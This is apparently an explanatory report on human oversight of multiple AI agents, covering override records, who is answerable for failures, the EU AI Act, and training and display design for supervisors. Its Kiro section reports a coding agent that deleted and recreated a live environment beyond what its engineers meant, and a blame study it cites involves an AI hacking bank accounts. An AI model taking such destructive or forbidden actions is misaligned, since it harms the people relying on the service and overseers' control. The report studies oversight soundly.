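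| When | Command sent at 2:31:10, in effect at 2:31:40 | To establish what the agents had already done |
| What they saw | A copy of the screen, and a note of the driver's call | To judge the decision by the information available |
| What they expected | "The shelf check can wait until three, and the van will still leave full" | To separate a wrong prediction from bad luck |
| What changed | One worker moved and the check cancelled, with the agents' settings and memory before and after | To reconstruct the situation for a replay |

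This list is based on the comparisons an investigator has to make, and its benefits still need testing. Software can record most of it automatically if the override record and the agents' logs use the same clock. The manager has to add what she expected to happen and anything she learned away from the screen. One sentence is usually enough, but she should write it before she knows the result. In an emergency, she should act first and dictate the note as soon as the situation is under control.

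Aviation shows why it is useful to record people's reasons when they act. The accident report on the Überlingen collision quotes the Tupolev's instructor as he chose to follow the controller, and his words explain the continued descent better than the aircraft's movements could.

A decision not to intervene also needs a record. If the evening manager sees a queue and decides to give the routing agent until 2:15 to clear it, the ordinary log will look the same as if he had never noticed the queue. A button marked "waiting until 2:15" would let him record the decision and inform his colleague.

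Companies may also need records that belong to an agent's supplier. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents require access to records relevant to an incident, along with independent review. It is best to agree on access before a failure, when the supplier has less reason to withhold the records. Staff may also withhold information. A manager who expects the record to count against her may write "followed procedure" instead of what she actually expected, and an investigator can learn very little from that.

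## Who is answerable when a person and several agents shaped the outcome?

Even a complete record of what caused a failure doesn't settle who should answer for it. A manager can help cause harm without having had a fair chance to prevent it, and a company can owe compensation when nobody in it was careless. The experiments on how people assign blame each involve a single AI system, usually in a written story, so they apply to groups of agents only by analogy.

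### Cause, opportunity, duty and liability

Suppose the garden centre whose 40 hoses were left off the van demands $5,000 for lost sales. The stock agent had recorded the hoses in the wrong aisle, and the day manager, who works for a temp agency, had cancelled the check that might have found them. A software company developed the agents, and the warehouse company is their deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The answers below are plausible, but they would vary with the contracts and the country.

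| | Helped cause the failure? | Fair chance to prevent it? | Duty to prevent it? | Liable to the garden centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day manager (operator) | Yes, she cancelled the check | Only if something cast doubt on the shelf records | Yes, she was in charge of staffing | Probably not in person |
| Agency (employer) | Only if it sent her without training | Yes, before her first shift | To train her, if its contract says so | Probably not, though the warehouse company might claim from it |
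| Warehouse company (deployer) | Yes, it let the agent change records without confirmation | Yes, when it set up the system | Yes | Yes, if it had promised the delivery |
| Software company (developer) | Yes, its agent made the error | Partly, by testing before the sale | To supply software that works as described | Depends on contracts and product law |

A fair chance requires enough information, a control that works and time to use it. The manager had the duty and helped cause the failure, but blaming her would be unfair if she had no reason to doubt the shelf records. The warehouse company may have to pay even if it set up the system carefully, because it promised the delivery.

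People's judgements roughly follow these distinctions. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for accidents involving AI. For pairs of parties that had both contributed unintentionally, the researchers compared whether each had an obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. The party that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But parties that met the same conditions received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. The distinctions therefore help to rank the parties by fault, but are of little use in setting each party's share.

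### Scapegoats, gaps and contracts

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term in a study of several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

This argument applies especially to supervisors of AI agents. Other people decide what the agents may do, what the supervisor sees and how many agents she watches, but her name is on the approval. Promises of human control make it easier to blame her. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", which Passi and Singh cite as an example of making the user responsible. A company could gain someone to blame by adding a supervisor, even if she can prevent very little.

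The main reply is that being closest to a failure doesn't prove that a person lacked control. Some operators get a clear warning, have a working stop button, and still don't press it. Elish's term applies only when the blame is misplaced, so someone first has to establish how much the operator could have done.

Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in 2004, the responsibility gap. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the perceived impossibility of assigning responsibility because AI is opaque. The case for a gap rests on the usual conditions for moral responsibility. *Don't blame me* describes these as having contributed to the outcome and having understood the situation well enough. When several agents are involved, each person may have a genuine excuse. The developer didn't know which other agents the warehouse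 would use, the warehouse company couldn't foresee how they would combine, and the manager couldn't see the error. If the agents can't be morally responsible either, then nobody is responsible for the outcome.

But people can be responsible for choosing to use a system they couldn't predict. If the warehouse company knew that the stock agent sometimes recorded the wrong aisle and still let it change records without confirmation, it accepted that risk. This argument is weaker when nobody could have known of the risk. Nyilasy and colleagues also mention Kiener's idea of "responsibility abundance", which describes the missing hoses better than a responsibility gap does. In a case of abundance, responsibility is hard to assign because there are too many candidates.

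A third view is that roles and contracts can assign responsibility in full, whatever anyone knew at the time. Nguyen and colleagues describe several legal tools that could do this. One is to treat an agent like an employee, whose share of the fault counts as the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for making one defendant liable for the full damages. Another tool is strict product liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU applies it to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Developers and deployers can then divide the cost by contract.

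A contract can give someone a duty without the means to carry it out. For example, a job description that makes one manager responsible for checking 500 decisions an hour creates a moral crumple zone. Product liability may not cover every failure of a group of agents, because a claim normally requires a defect, and in a coordination failure each agent may work as its supplier described.

The contractual view is the most useful for compensation, since the garden centre needs someone to pay. It doesn't settle whether the warehouse company should discipline the manager. Elish's question about how much control the manager had matters more for that decision.

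### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, an AWS service that shows customers their spending failed in one region. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* says the newspaper's sources were four unnamed people, who said the disruption lasted 13 hours.

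Amazon responded on its website that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". In the statement, it called the interruption brief and extremely limited but did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Both accounts of the cause could therefore be true. Kiro may have made a bad choice and been able to carry it out only because someone had given the engineer's role too many permissions.

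Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the operator's permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, contrary to normal practice. What these two facts imply depends on which account is right:

| | If the agent's choice was the main cause | If user error was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | They turned a bad choice into an outage, so whoever granted them shares the responsibility | They were the error, and the person who set up the role made it |
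| No second approval | Nobody else had to check the agent's choice before it took effect | Nobody else had to check the engineer's work, so one mistake was enough |

The engineer who used Kiro may not be the user who made the error. Amazon doesn't say who misconfigured the role. If an administrator did, the engineer may not have known that the agent could delete the environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that this engineer had more permissions than usual.

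Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions did allow that, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have been as likely to delete the environment. Settling that question would require comparing how often people and agents with the same permissions make such choices. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that they are equally common.

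In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) objects that the engineers authorised Kiro to help with coding, not to judge that deleting a live environment was the right repair. On this view, having a permission is different from having consent to use it in a particular way. This is a good distinction, but it also makes the broad permissions harder to excuse, because they let the agent go beyond what the engineers meant.

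Amazon developed and deployed the product and employed the person using it, so it is answerable whichever was at fault. Calling the outage user error moves the blame from a product Amazon sells to a person who works there. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a remedy that only the company could impose.

A later dispute concerned outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It again called this user error and said the cause was unrelated to AI, but acknowledged that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The term "user error" covers only the engineer's part and leaves out the tool that gave the advice, whoever left the wiki out of date, and the people who designed the systems that let the error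 spread.

### Whom people blame

Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether people hold a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI. They ran four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, using stories in which a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake in processing loans. The stories didn't reveal which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as that person. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which seemed to explain the difference. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, and every story took place at a bank.

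The result changes when the AI clearly chose the harmful step. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed an AI more than its user when the user asked it to make money and it hacked bank accounts to do so. This is compatible with the result from Nyilasy and colleagues, who compared people in different teams rather than a person with an AI. After a failure in a group of agents, it is often unclear who erred, so the earlier bank studies are the closer comparison, and they suggest more blame for the supervisor.

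Blaming an AI doesn't necessarily protect the people around it, because an AI can't pay. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Three participants had started with the same shares, 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI, but they redistributed the AI's share differently:

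| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Victim and user take more than their proportion | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The second participant rescaled the remaining shares to total 100%. If the AI had a% of the fault, a party that had s% now has 100s/(100 − a)%. With the AI's share at 15%, the deployer's 40% becomes 100 × 40/85, or about 47%. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the user or the victim. In 26 of 95 answers, the user, the victim or both received more than rescaling would give them. This can be costly for victims, because under the American rule of contributory negligence a victim with any share of the fault may receive nothing.

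Supervisors may also feel less responsible than others think they are. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, an AI system left participants with six, four, two or one possible action. Those with one action felt less responsible for a crash than the rest, but they didn't hold the developer more responsible. Two actions were enough to remove the difference. A company could exploit this by adding a second option that nobody would sensibly choose, so that staff feel responsible for a decision they didn't really make.

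### Does expected blame lead to too few overrides or too many?

Doctors already face this question when they disagree with an AI. In the experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions. In the case of a missed brain bleed, the share who sided against the radiologist depended on what the AI had found:

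| What participants learned | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | One-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

A radiologist who expects such a jury has good reason to follow an AI that reports a problem. If it is a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary scan but is unlikely to sue over it. Following the AI is also safer for her when it reports nothing, since jurors blamed a radiologist slightly less for missing a problem when the AI had missed it too.

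Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found a similar preference for following the AI. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and told each one about a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI's recommended dose of a cancer drug led to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| The AI recommended | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected |
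|---|---|---|
| The standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| An unusual dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Even a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose received a lower rating than one who accepted the advice. Because every story ended in harm, the experiment doesn't show how people judge an override that turns out well.

Whether such blame distorts decisions depends on how it compares with the actual costs. Let p be the chance that an agent's recommendation is wrong. Suppose a manager expects blame F if she follows a wrong recommendation and blame V if she overrides a right one. To minimise her expected blame, she should override when pF > (1 − p)V, or

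p > V/(V + F)

The company's best threshold is calculated the same way, with costs in place of blame. If following a wrong recommendation costs the company twice as much as overriding a right one, the company is better off with an override whenever p is above 1/3. If the manager expects three times as much blame for overriding a right recommendation as for following a wrong one, she will override only when p is above 3/4. She will therefore fail to override when she should if p is between 1/3 and 3/4. If she expected blame only for following wrong recommendations, her threshold would be zero and she would override too often.

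A little direct evidence suggests that fear of blame reduces overrides. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, three times with results from a fake AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI wrongly reported a problem, the radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up in 86.0% of readings if they believed its result would stay on record, and in 80.5% if they believed it would not. The researchers thought radiologists were less willing to disagree with the AI when the disagreement would be on record. But the analysis covered only five radiologists and eight X-rays with this kind of error, so the difference amounts to about two readings out of forty.

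Expected blame can also lead people to override good advice. In the experiment on image concerns, people followed good advice less often when they cared how they looked to others. Sometimes a person risks blame either way, as did someone who had to approve or delay a security patch before the November 2026 outages. On balance, the evidence suggests that expected blame leads to too few overrides, but most of it comes from invented medical cases in which the AI's result was available to a jury.

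A company or hospital can change the consequences people expect to face. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake. Penn State notes that the study didn't explore the reasons. If jurors were rewarding visible care, the second review would be worthwhile only if it also caught errors, since a review that only impresses jurors takes time without protecting patients.

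### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. Its rules on human oversight cover systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit and policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the provider (usually the developer) must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

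The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and in some cases report a risk and suspend use, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024).

Both articles place the duties on companies and public bodies. A supervisor must be able to override the system, but the articles don't make her personally liable if she fails to. This gives her some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, although her employer can still discipline her under her contract.

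These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them but left the main wording on oversight unchanged. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

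### Do the duties fit one supervisor and many agents?

Article 14 lists what a supervisor must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each requirement makes sense for a single system, but most become harder to meet when several agents react to one another.

| The supervisor must be able to | Difficulty with a group of agents |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Understanding each agent isn't enough to predict the group |
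| Stay aware of automation bias | Agents built on the same model may agree on the same mistake, which looks like confirmation |
| Interpret the output correctly | A recommendation may not mention its effect on other agents |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Other agents may already have acted on it |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Stopping one agent may leave the others working from its last, outdated entry |

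The wording refers to "the high-risk AI system", so its effect depends heavily on what counts as one system. If a single supplier sells the three warehouse agents as a package, it might have to show that a person can oversee the package. If three suppliers sell them separately, each could show that its own agent is easy to stop, and nobody would have tested whether the manager can control all three. The requirement may not cover every agent. The staffing agent could be high-risk if it assigns work based on how individual workers behave, while the routing agent probably isn't.

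Huang criticises Article 14 for not specifying the level at which oversight must take place. A person can approve 47 separate steps, each of them reasonable, without seeing their combined result. The requirement that oversight suit the context of use could answer part of this objection, since the other agents are arguably part of that context, but a regulator or court would have to interpret the requirement that way.

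For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for uses such as policing and border control where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. No such rule applies to high-risk systems in general. Even after 2027, the articles would not by themselves require the second approval that was missing in the Kiro case.

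Article 26 fits groups of agents better because it concerns the supervisor's working conditions rather than the design of one product. A manager who can stop everything but can't hold back just one agent arguably lacks the necessary authority, and one who has to watch ten agents while running a warehouse may lack the necessary support. Passi and Singh recommend something similar but explicitly include time, which Article 26 doesn't mention. The article also doesn't limit the number of agents per person, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A company could therefore train a manager properly for each of ten agents, assign her all ten at once, and argue that it had complied.

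## Can training teach people when and how to intervene?

From December 2027, European law will require companies to give the people who oversee many high-risk AI systems the training they need. Whether that training prevents override errors depends on which of at least four things it improves, since a person can get better at one and stay poor at the rest.

| What training may change | What the day manager would learn | How to find out whether she has |
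|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of each agent | The routing agent recalculates every fifteen minutes | Ask her |
| Prediction of the group | If the hoses move to aisle 4, the queue will follow | Ask for a forecast, then run the agents |
| The decision to act or wait | Hold a command back until just after the recalculation | Compare her timing with the best available |
| Coordination with colleagues | Tell the evening manager before moving his pickers | Count contradictory commands |

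For people who supervise AI agents, the closest evidence comes from experiments that had other purposes. Narayanan and Feigh gave some participants the accurate explanation, which increased their knowledge but didn't improve their decisions. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as they handled more requests, so experience isn't enough either. More direct tests of what people can learn used a simulated robot swarm and a single decision aid.

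### Learning when to give a command

A swarm sometimes does better if its operator waits before redirecting it, a property known as neglect benevolence. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) studied whether people can learn how long to wait. While a swarm was moving into one shape, the operator had to choose when to command it to form another. The researchers compared that moment with the best one, which they could calculate.

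The right moment to intervene is hard to see. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, explains that people recognise group movement from cues such as a shared direction and speed, and that a swarm changing formation offers few of these. The researchers therefore tried displaying the swarm's consensus variables, which are values that the robots gradually come to share as they form a shape.

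An example shows why such a display might help. Three robots have to line up two metres apart, so their places in the line are 0, 2 and 4. Each robot subtracts its place from its current position, and the display shows the result as a marker. At positions 5, 8 and 8 the results are 5, 6 and 4, so the line isn't ready. When the robots reach 5, 7 and 9, all three results are 5 and the line is ready. An operator can see three markers merging into one more easily than she can judge whether a half-formed shape is nearly right.

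Participants in one experiment learned over time to approximate the best moment to give a robot swarm a command, and displays could improve their performance, according to *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015). But *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues, notes in a summary of earlier work that people's commands almost always came before the best moment. In one demonstration that Sycara describes, a command after 10.0 seconds came too early, and the best moment was at 20.6 seconds.

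Early commands don't prove that people had stopped learning. Someone whose timing varies by a few seconds should aim for the side where a mistake adds less time, and in some swarms that may be the early side. In the numerical example used earlier to explain neglect benevolence, it is the late side. The best wait there is 0.7 time units, which gives a total time of 0.7, while a wait of 0.4 gives a total of 12.7 and a wait of 1.0 gives 10.7. An operator in that system would gain nothing by aiming early, and would still lose a lot of time if the wait were only approximately right.

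If most people err in the same direction, a trainer can at least tell them so. Kolling and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a target search, in which operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm settle between commands. Waiting a little longer than feels right could be a useful rule for such swarms, but it would be dangerous for a failure that grows. Kolling and colleagues consider it an open question which conditions allow people to learn good timing.

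A company could let software calculate the timing, but staff would have to learn to use that too. Li and colleagues asked 21 people to steer ten simulated robots around obstacles by planning a sequence of swarm behaviours. Eleven of them had an aid that chose the best behaviours for whatever durations they entered. After a ten-minute introduction and a few practice maps, these eleven used the aid for only 25.3% of their sequences. Frequent users produced shorter paths, but they had chosen to use the aid, so they may have been better at the task anyway.

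After each practice map, the ten people without the aid were instead shown the best behaviours for the durations they had last entered. Their paths in the test were not detectably longer than those of the people with the aid (p = 0.44). Good feedback in training may therefore help about as much as an aid that people seldom use. The experiment can't establish this, because it had so few participants and no group that went without both the aid and the feedback.

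### Letting trainees see the automation fail

A manager who has never seen an agent fail may not look for failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether letting trainees experience such failures helps. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up readings from the equipment.

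All participants first practised finding faults by hand and were warned that the aid might fail. During training with the aid, one group saw it report all ten faults correctly. For the other group, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure they found out. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and encountered fourteen faults. The aid handled most of them correctly, but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

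| Result | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute shortly before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The fall from 80% to 18.2% is large but based on few people. The percentages fit eight people out of ten and two out of eleven, so the comparison apparently leaves out two of the 23 participants in the analysis. Even with so few people, chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p < 0.01).

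The advantage was gone by the second missed fault, because by then the other group had experienced a failure too. In effect, the training gave people their first surprise in the classroom instead of on the job. This matters much more when the first surprise on the job could be a blackout than when it would be a late delivery.

Errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, did not fall. Students who had learned that the alarm could miss a fault watched the equipment more closely when no alarm sounded, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than other students did. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed for a proper check. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which trainees who had experienced false diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch more closely when no alarm sounded.

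So the trainees learned to distrust one function of the aid, but their trust in the other did not change. A course for warehouse managers would need to include both a jam that no agent reports and a confident recommendation that is wrong. With three agents, it would need to cover both kinds of failure for each agent.

Checking more readings is not always enough. Of the students who followed the false diagnosis, 20% had looked at every reading that proved it wrong but failed to recognise what the readings meant. These students needed practice in interpreting them. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had also been more thorough on earlier faults, checking 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who accepted it.

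### Do the lessons carry over to another system?

Those students didn't apply what they had learned about one function of a device to another function of it. This is a poor sign for companies that hope to train staff in a simulation and then have them supervise different agents. But the students had learned to be suspicious of one function, and that lesson may transfer less well than an understanding of delays would.

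Management games such as Sterman's Beer Game let people experience the delays that make corrections go wrong. Sterman didn't test whether playing makes people better at managing other systems. What players can apply elsewhere probably depends on which rule they learn. For example, two managers who practise with orders that take three periods to arrive could both learn to do well, one by waiting three periods before ordering again and the other by subtracting what is already on order.

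The two managers then move to a warehouse where orders take five periods to arrive and stock is 40 hoses short. Each orders 40 in period 1. In period 4 stock is still 40 short, so the manager who waits three periods orders another 40 and ends up with a surplus of 40. Her colleague subtracts the 40 on order from the shortfall and orders nothing. They would have scored the same on a test of the original system, so a trainer who wants to know what they learned has to change the delay.

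Realistic simulations can also teach bad habits when feedback comes late. Players in Parakh and Feigh's study, who learned their scores only at the end of a naval battle, often corrected the adviser that mattered less. More games with the same late score might only have strengthened that habit. A trainer can stop a simulation, go back to the decision and run the alternative, which real work doesn't allow.

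### Practising as a team

Since about 1980, airlines have trained crews to coordinate through what is called crew resource management. Crews practise stating their intentions, questioning each other's decisions, dividing the work and checking each other. The training followed accidents such as one near Portland, Oregon, in 1978. An airliner ran out of fuel while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem, although his crew had mentioned the fuel.

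The copilot's objection before the Überlingen collision went unheeded, which shows that speaking up is not enough. A course that teaches junior staff to object also has to teach senior staff to stop and answer.

The evidence that this training changes behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents. Evaluators have mostly asked crews what they thought of it, tested what they remembered or watched them in simulators. Accidents are too rare to show whether the training prevents them. Suppose an airline makes 200,000 flights a year with one serious accident per million flights, and training halves the risk. Over ten years the airline would expect one accident instead of two. It would have about a 37% chance of no accident with the training and a 14% chance without it, so ten years without an accident would be weak evidence that the training worked. Aircraft and warning devices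 also improved while airlines were introducing the training, which makes it hard to attribute a fall in accidents to any one of these changes.

Software companies rehearse outages for a similar purpose. Engineers switch off a server or cut the connection to a database, usually while experienced staff are present. The team on call then has to notice, contain and repair the failure. A rehearsal at Knight Capital could have forced someone to decide in advance when to disconnect the order router. Amazon's promised tests of its recovery process should help in a similar way.

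Outages are common enough for a company to measure whether rehearsals shorten them, but the evidence for rehearsals still comes largely from companies' own accounts. Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret, because rehearsals also reveal technical faults, such as a backup that doesn't start, and fixing these speeds up recovery whether or not anyone has learned anything. The difference hardly matters to the company, but it matters to anyone who wants to apply the method to agents that a supplier updates every few weeks. The technical fixes may no longer work after an update, while good habits might still help.

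### Is complacency beyond the reach of training?

Some researchers doubt that training can do much to reduce inattention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. It finds both problems in experts as well as beginners, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

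People can be expected to check reliable automation less over time, because checking takes time and seldom finds anything. Suppose a trainee has seen an agent make two wrong recommendations out of ten. A check takes two minutes and catching a wrong recommendation saves 100 minutes, so checking saves time overall only if more than 2% of recommendations are wrong. If she judges the agent by its whole record, she will stop checking after ninety correct recommendations in a row, which bring the record to two wrong out of a hundred. Her reasoning is sound. If the agent's actual error rate is below 2%, stopping is also the right choice, and a trainer who persuaded her to continue would be wasting her time.

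Real people may forget more slowly than that. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found that failures of such an aid affected people more strongly than a period of reliable work did. In the life support experiment, however, only nine correctly reported faults came between the training and the first missed one, all on the same day, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lesson would have lasted a month.

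The same experiment supports about half of the objection. A warning alone left most people unprepared for the first missed fault, which is consistent with the review, and training with missed alarms did not help with false diagnoses. But the training sharply reduced one kind of automation bias for a time. "Cannot be prevented" is therefore too pessimistic if it means that training makes no difference, though it is fair if it means that some errors will remain.

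A company should probably assume that the effects of such training wear off, and repeat it. It should also look at the manager's other tasks. According to the review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, and no course will help a manager who has to unload a van while she watches three agents. Training is least useful where errors are both very rare and very damaging, because the supervisor will keep learning from ordinary experience that checking seems pointless.

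### An exercise for the two warehouse managers

The warehouse company could connect copies of its three agents to a simulated warehouse and have both managers work through twelve half-hour episodes, each sped up to last ten minutes. In four episodes, a queue clears by itself. In another four, a loading door has jammed, and in two of those no agent reports it. In the last four, the staffing agent makes a recommendation, which is wrong in two of them. In half of the twelve episodes, only one manager receives an important message, such as a driver's phone call.

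The simulation pauses when a problem begins, or every few minutes if none is visible. Each manager privately writes down how many trolleys they expect to be queuing in fifteen minutes and whether to act or wait. The simulation then resumes, and the managers can talk and send commands as they would at work. Afterwards, the trainer runs the episode a hundred times with their choice and a hundred times with the main alternative, and shows them the average result of each.

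| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A short quiz before the first episode | Knowledge of each agent |
| Gap between the forecast queue and the real one | Prediction of the group |
| Extra late orders compared with the best option | The decision to act or wait |
| Unreported jams that a manager noticed | Attention when no alarm sounds |
| Wrong recommendations rejected and right ones accepted | Checking, as opposed to distrusting everything |
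| Messages passed on in time, and commands that cancelled a colleague's | Coordination |

A month later, the managers would repeat the exercise with new episodes. In half of them, the routing agent would recalculate every five minutes instead of every fifteen, which the managers could discover by checking its settings. If they did badly in all the episodes, they would have forgotten what they learned. If they did badly only with the new schedule, they would have learned to wait until a quarter past instead of checking when the agent recalculates.

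The results would show these two managers where they are weak, but not whether the course works. A manager who noticed one of two unreported jams the first time and both the second time may just have been lucky. A company with twenty warehouses could learn more by training the managers at ten of them, chosen at random, and comparing late orders between the two groups over the next few months before training the rest.

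## Which interface designs reduce override errors?

The effects of a training course wear off, and every new employee has to take it, whereas a display or a built-in limit is present on every shift. The design still has to suit the error. A forecast of the agents' behaviour helps a manager who can't tell whether to wait, but not one whose colleague keeps cancelling her commands. Most of the experiments used simulated robot swarms, and many tools for AI agents have little evidence to support them beyond their designers' own reports.

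### Displays of what the group will do next

An operator who sees only the current state has to work out what the agents have already set in motion. A display can do part of that work. At ten past two, the warehouse screen might look like this:

| | Now | Already under way | Expected once that has finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in aisle 9 | 12 | 4 leaving for the loading doors | 8 |
| Hoses compared with target | −40 | 40 on order | 0 |
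| Trolleys in the queue | 9 | Routing agent recalculates at 2:15 | 0 to 9 |

The middle column helps prevent the manager from ordering the same hoses twice, because the manager no longer has to remember the first order. The last column is harder to fill in because it requires a model of how the agents react to one another, and the forecast for the queue may have to be a wide range.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested whether a predictive display reduces misjudgements caused by delay. Twenty-one people steered a simulated swarm of 40 robots around a field with 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a swarm that broke apart would find fewer. After each command, every robot took up the new direction with a random error,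 then gradually corrected it by averaging its direction with its neighbours'.

Each participant worked under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots and the picture on the screen was ten seconds old. The third had the same delay, but the screen also showed a lighter shadow of each robot where it would be by the time a command could take effect if it kept going straight.

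| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Area covered where targets were common (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With the display, people recovered about two-thirds of the targets they had lost because of the delay. Their results did not differ significantly from results without any delay (p = 0.467 for targets), and Walker and colleagues conclude from this that the display removed the harm. But with only 21 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also report no test comparing results under the delay with and without the display.

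The number of commands matters more for override errors. The delay made people wait to see what each command had done, so they gave 36% fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. They still found fewer targets, presumably because they were relying on outdated information. The display hardly changed how many commands people gave, so it seems to have helped them choose better ones. Displays also helped people time their commands in the 2015 experiment on neglect benevolence.

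The forecast was easy to make because the robots drove at a constant speed between commands. But the warehouse agents revise their plans, and a forecast that lacks data about the jammed door would encourage the manager to wait when she should act. She could at least judge how much to trust the forecast if the screen also showed how far off recent ones were.

Later work on swarms has covered more of the interface but tested it less strictly. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) derives ten design principles from earlier research and presents a tablet interface based on them. Thirty-one people used it to guide 20 simulated robots to a target past hazards that could disable the robots. Users marked dangerous squares on a map, which the robots then avoided, and swiped to push nearby trapped robots free. The marks stayed on the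 map and alerts included map coordinates, so users had less to remember.

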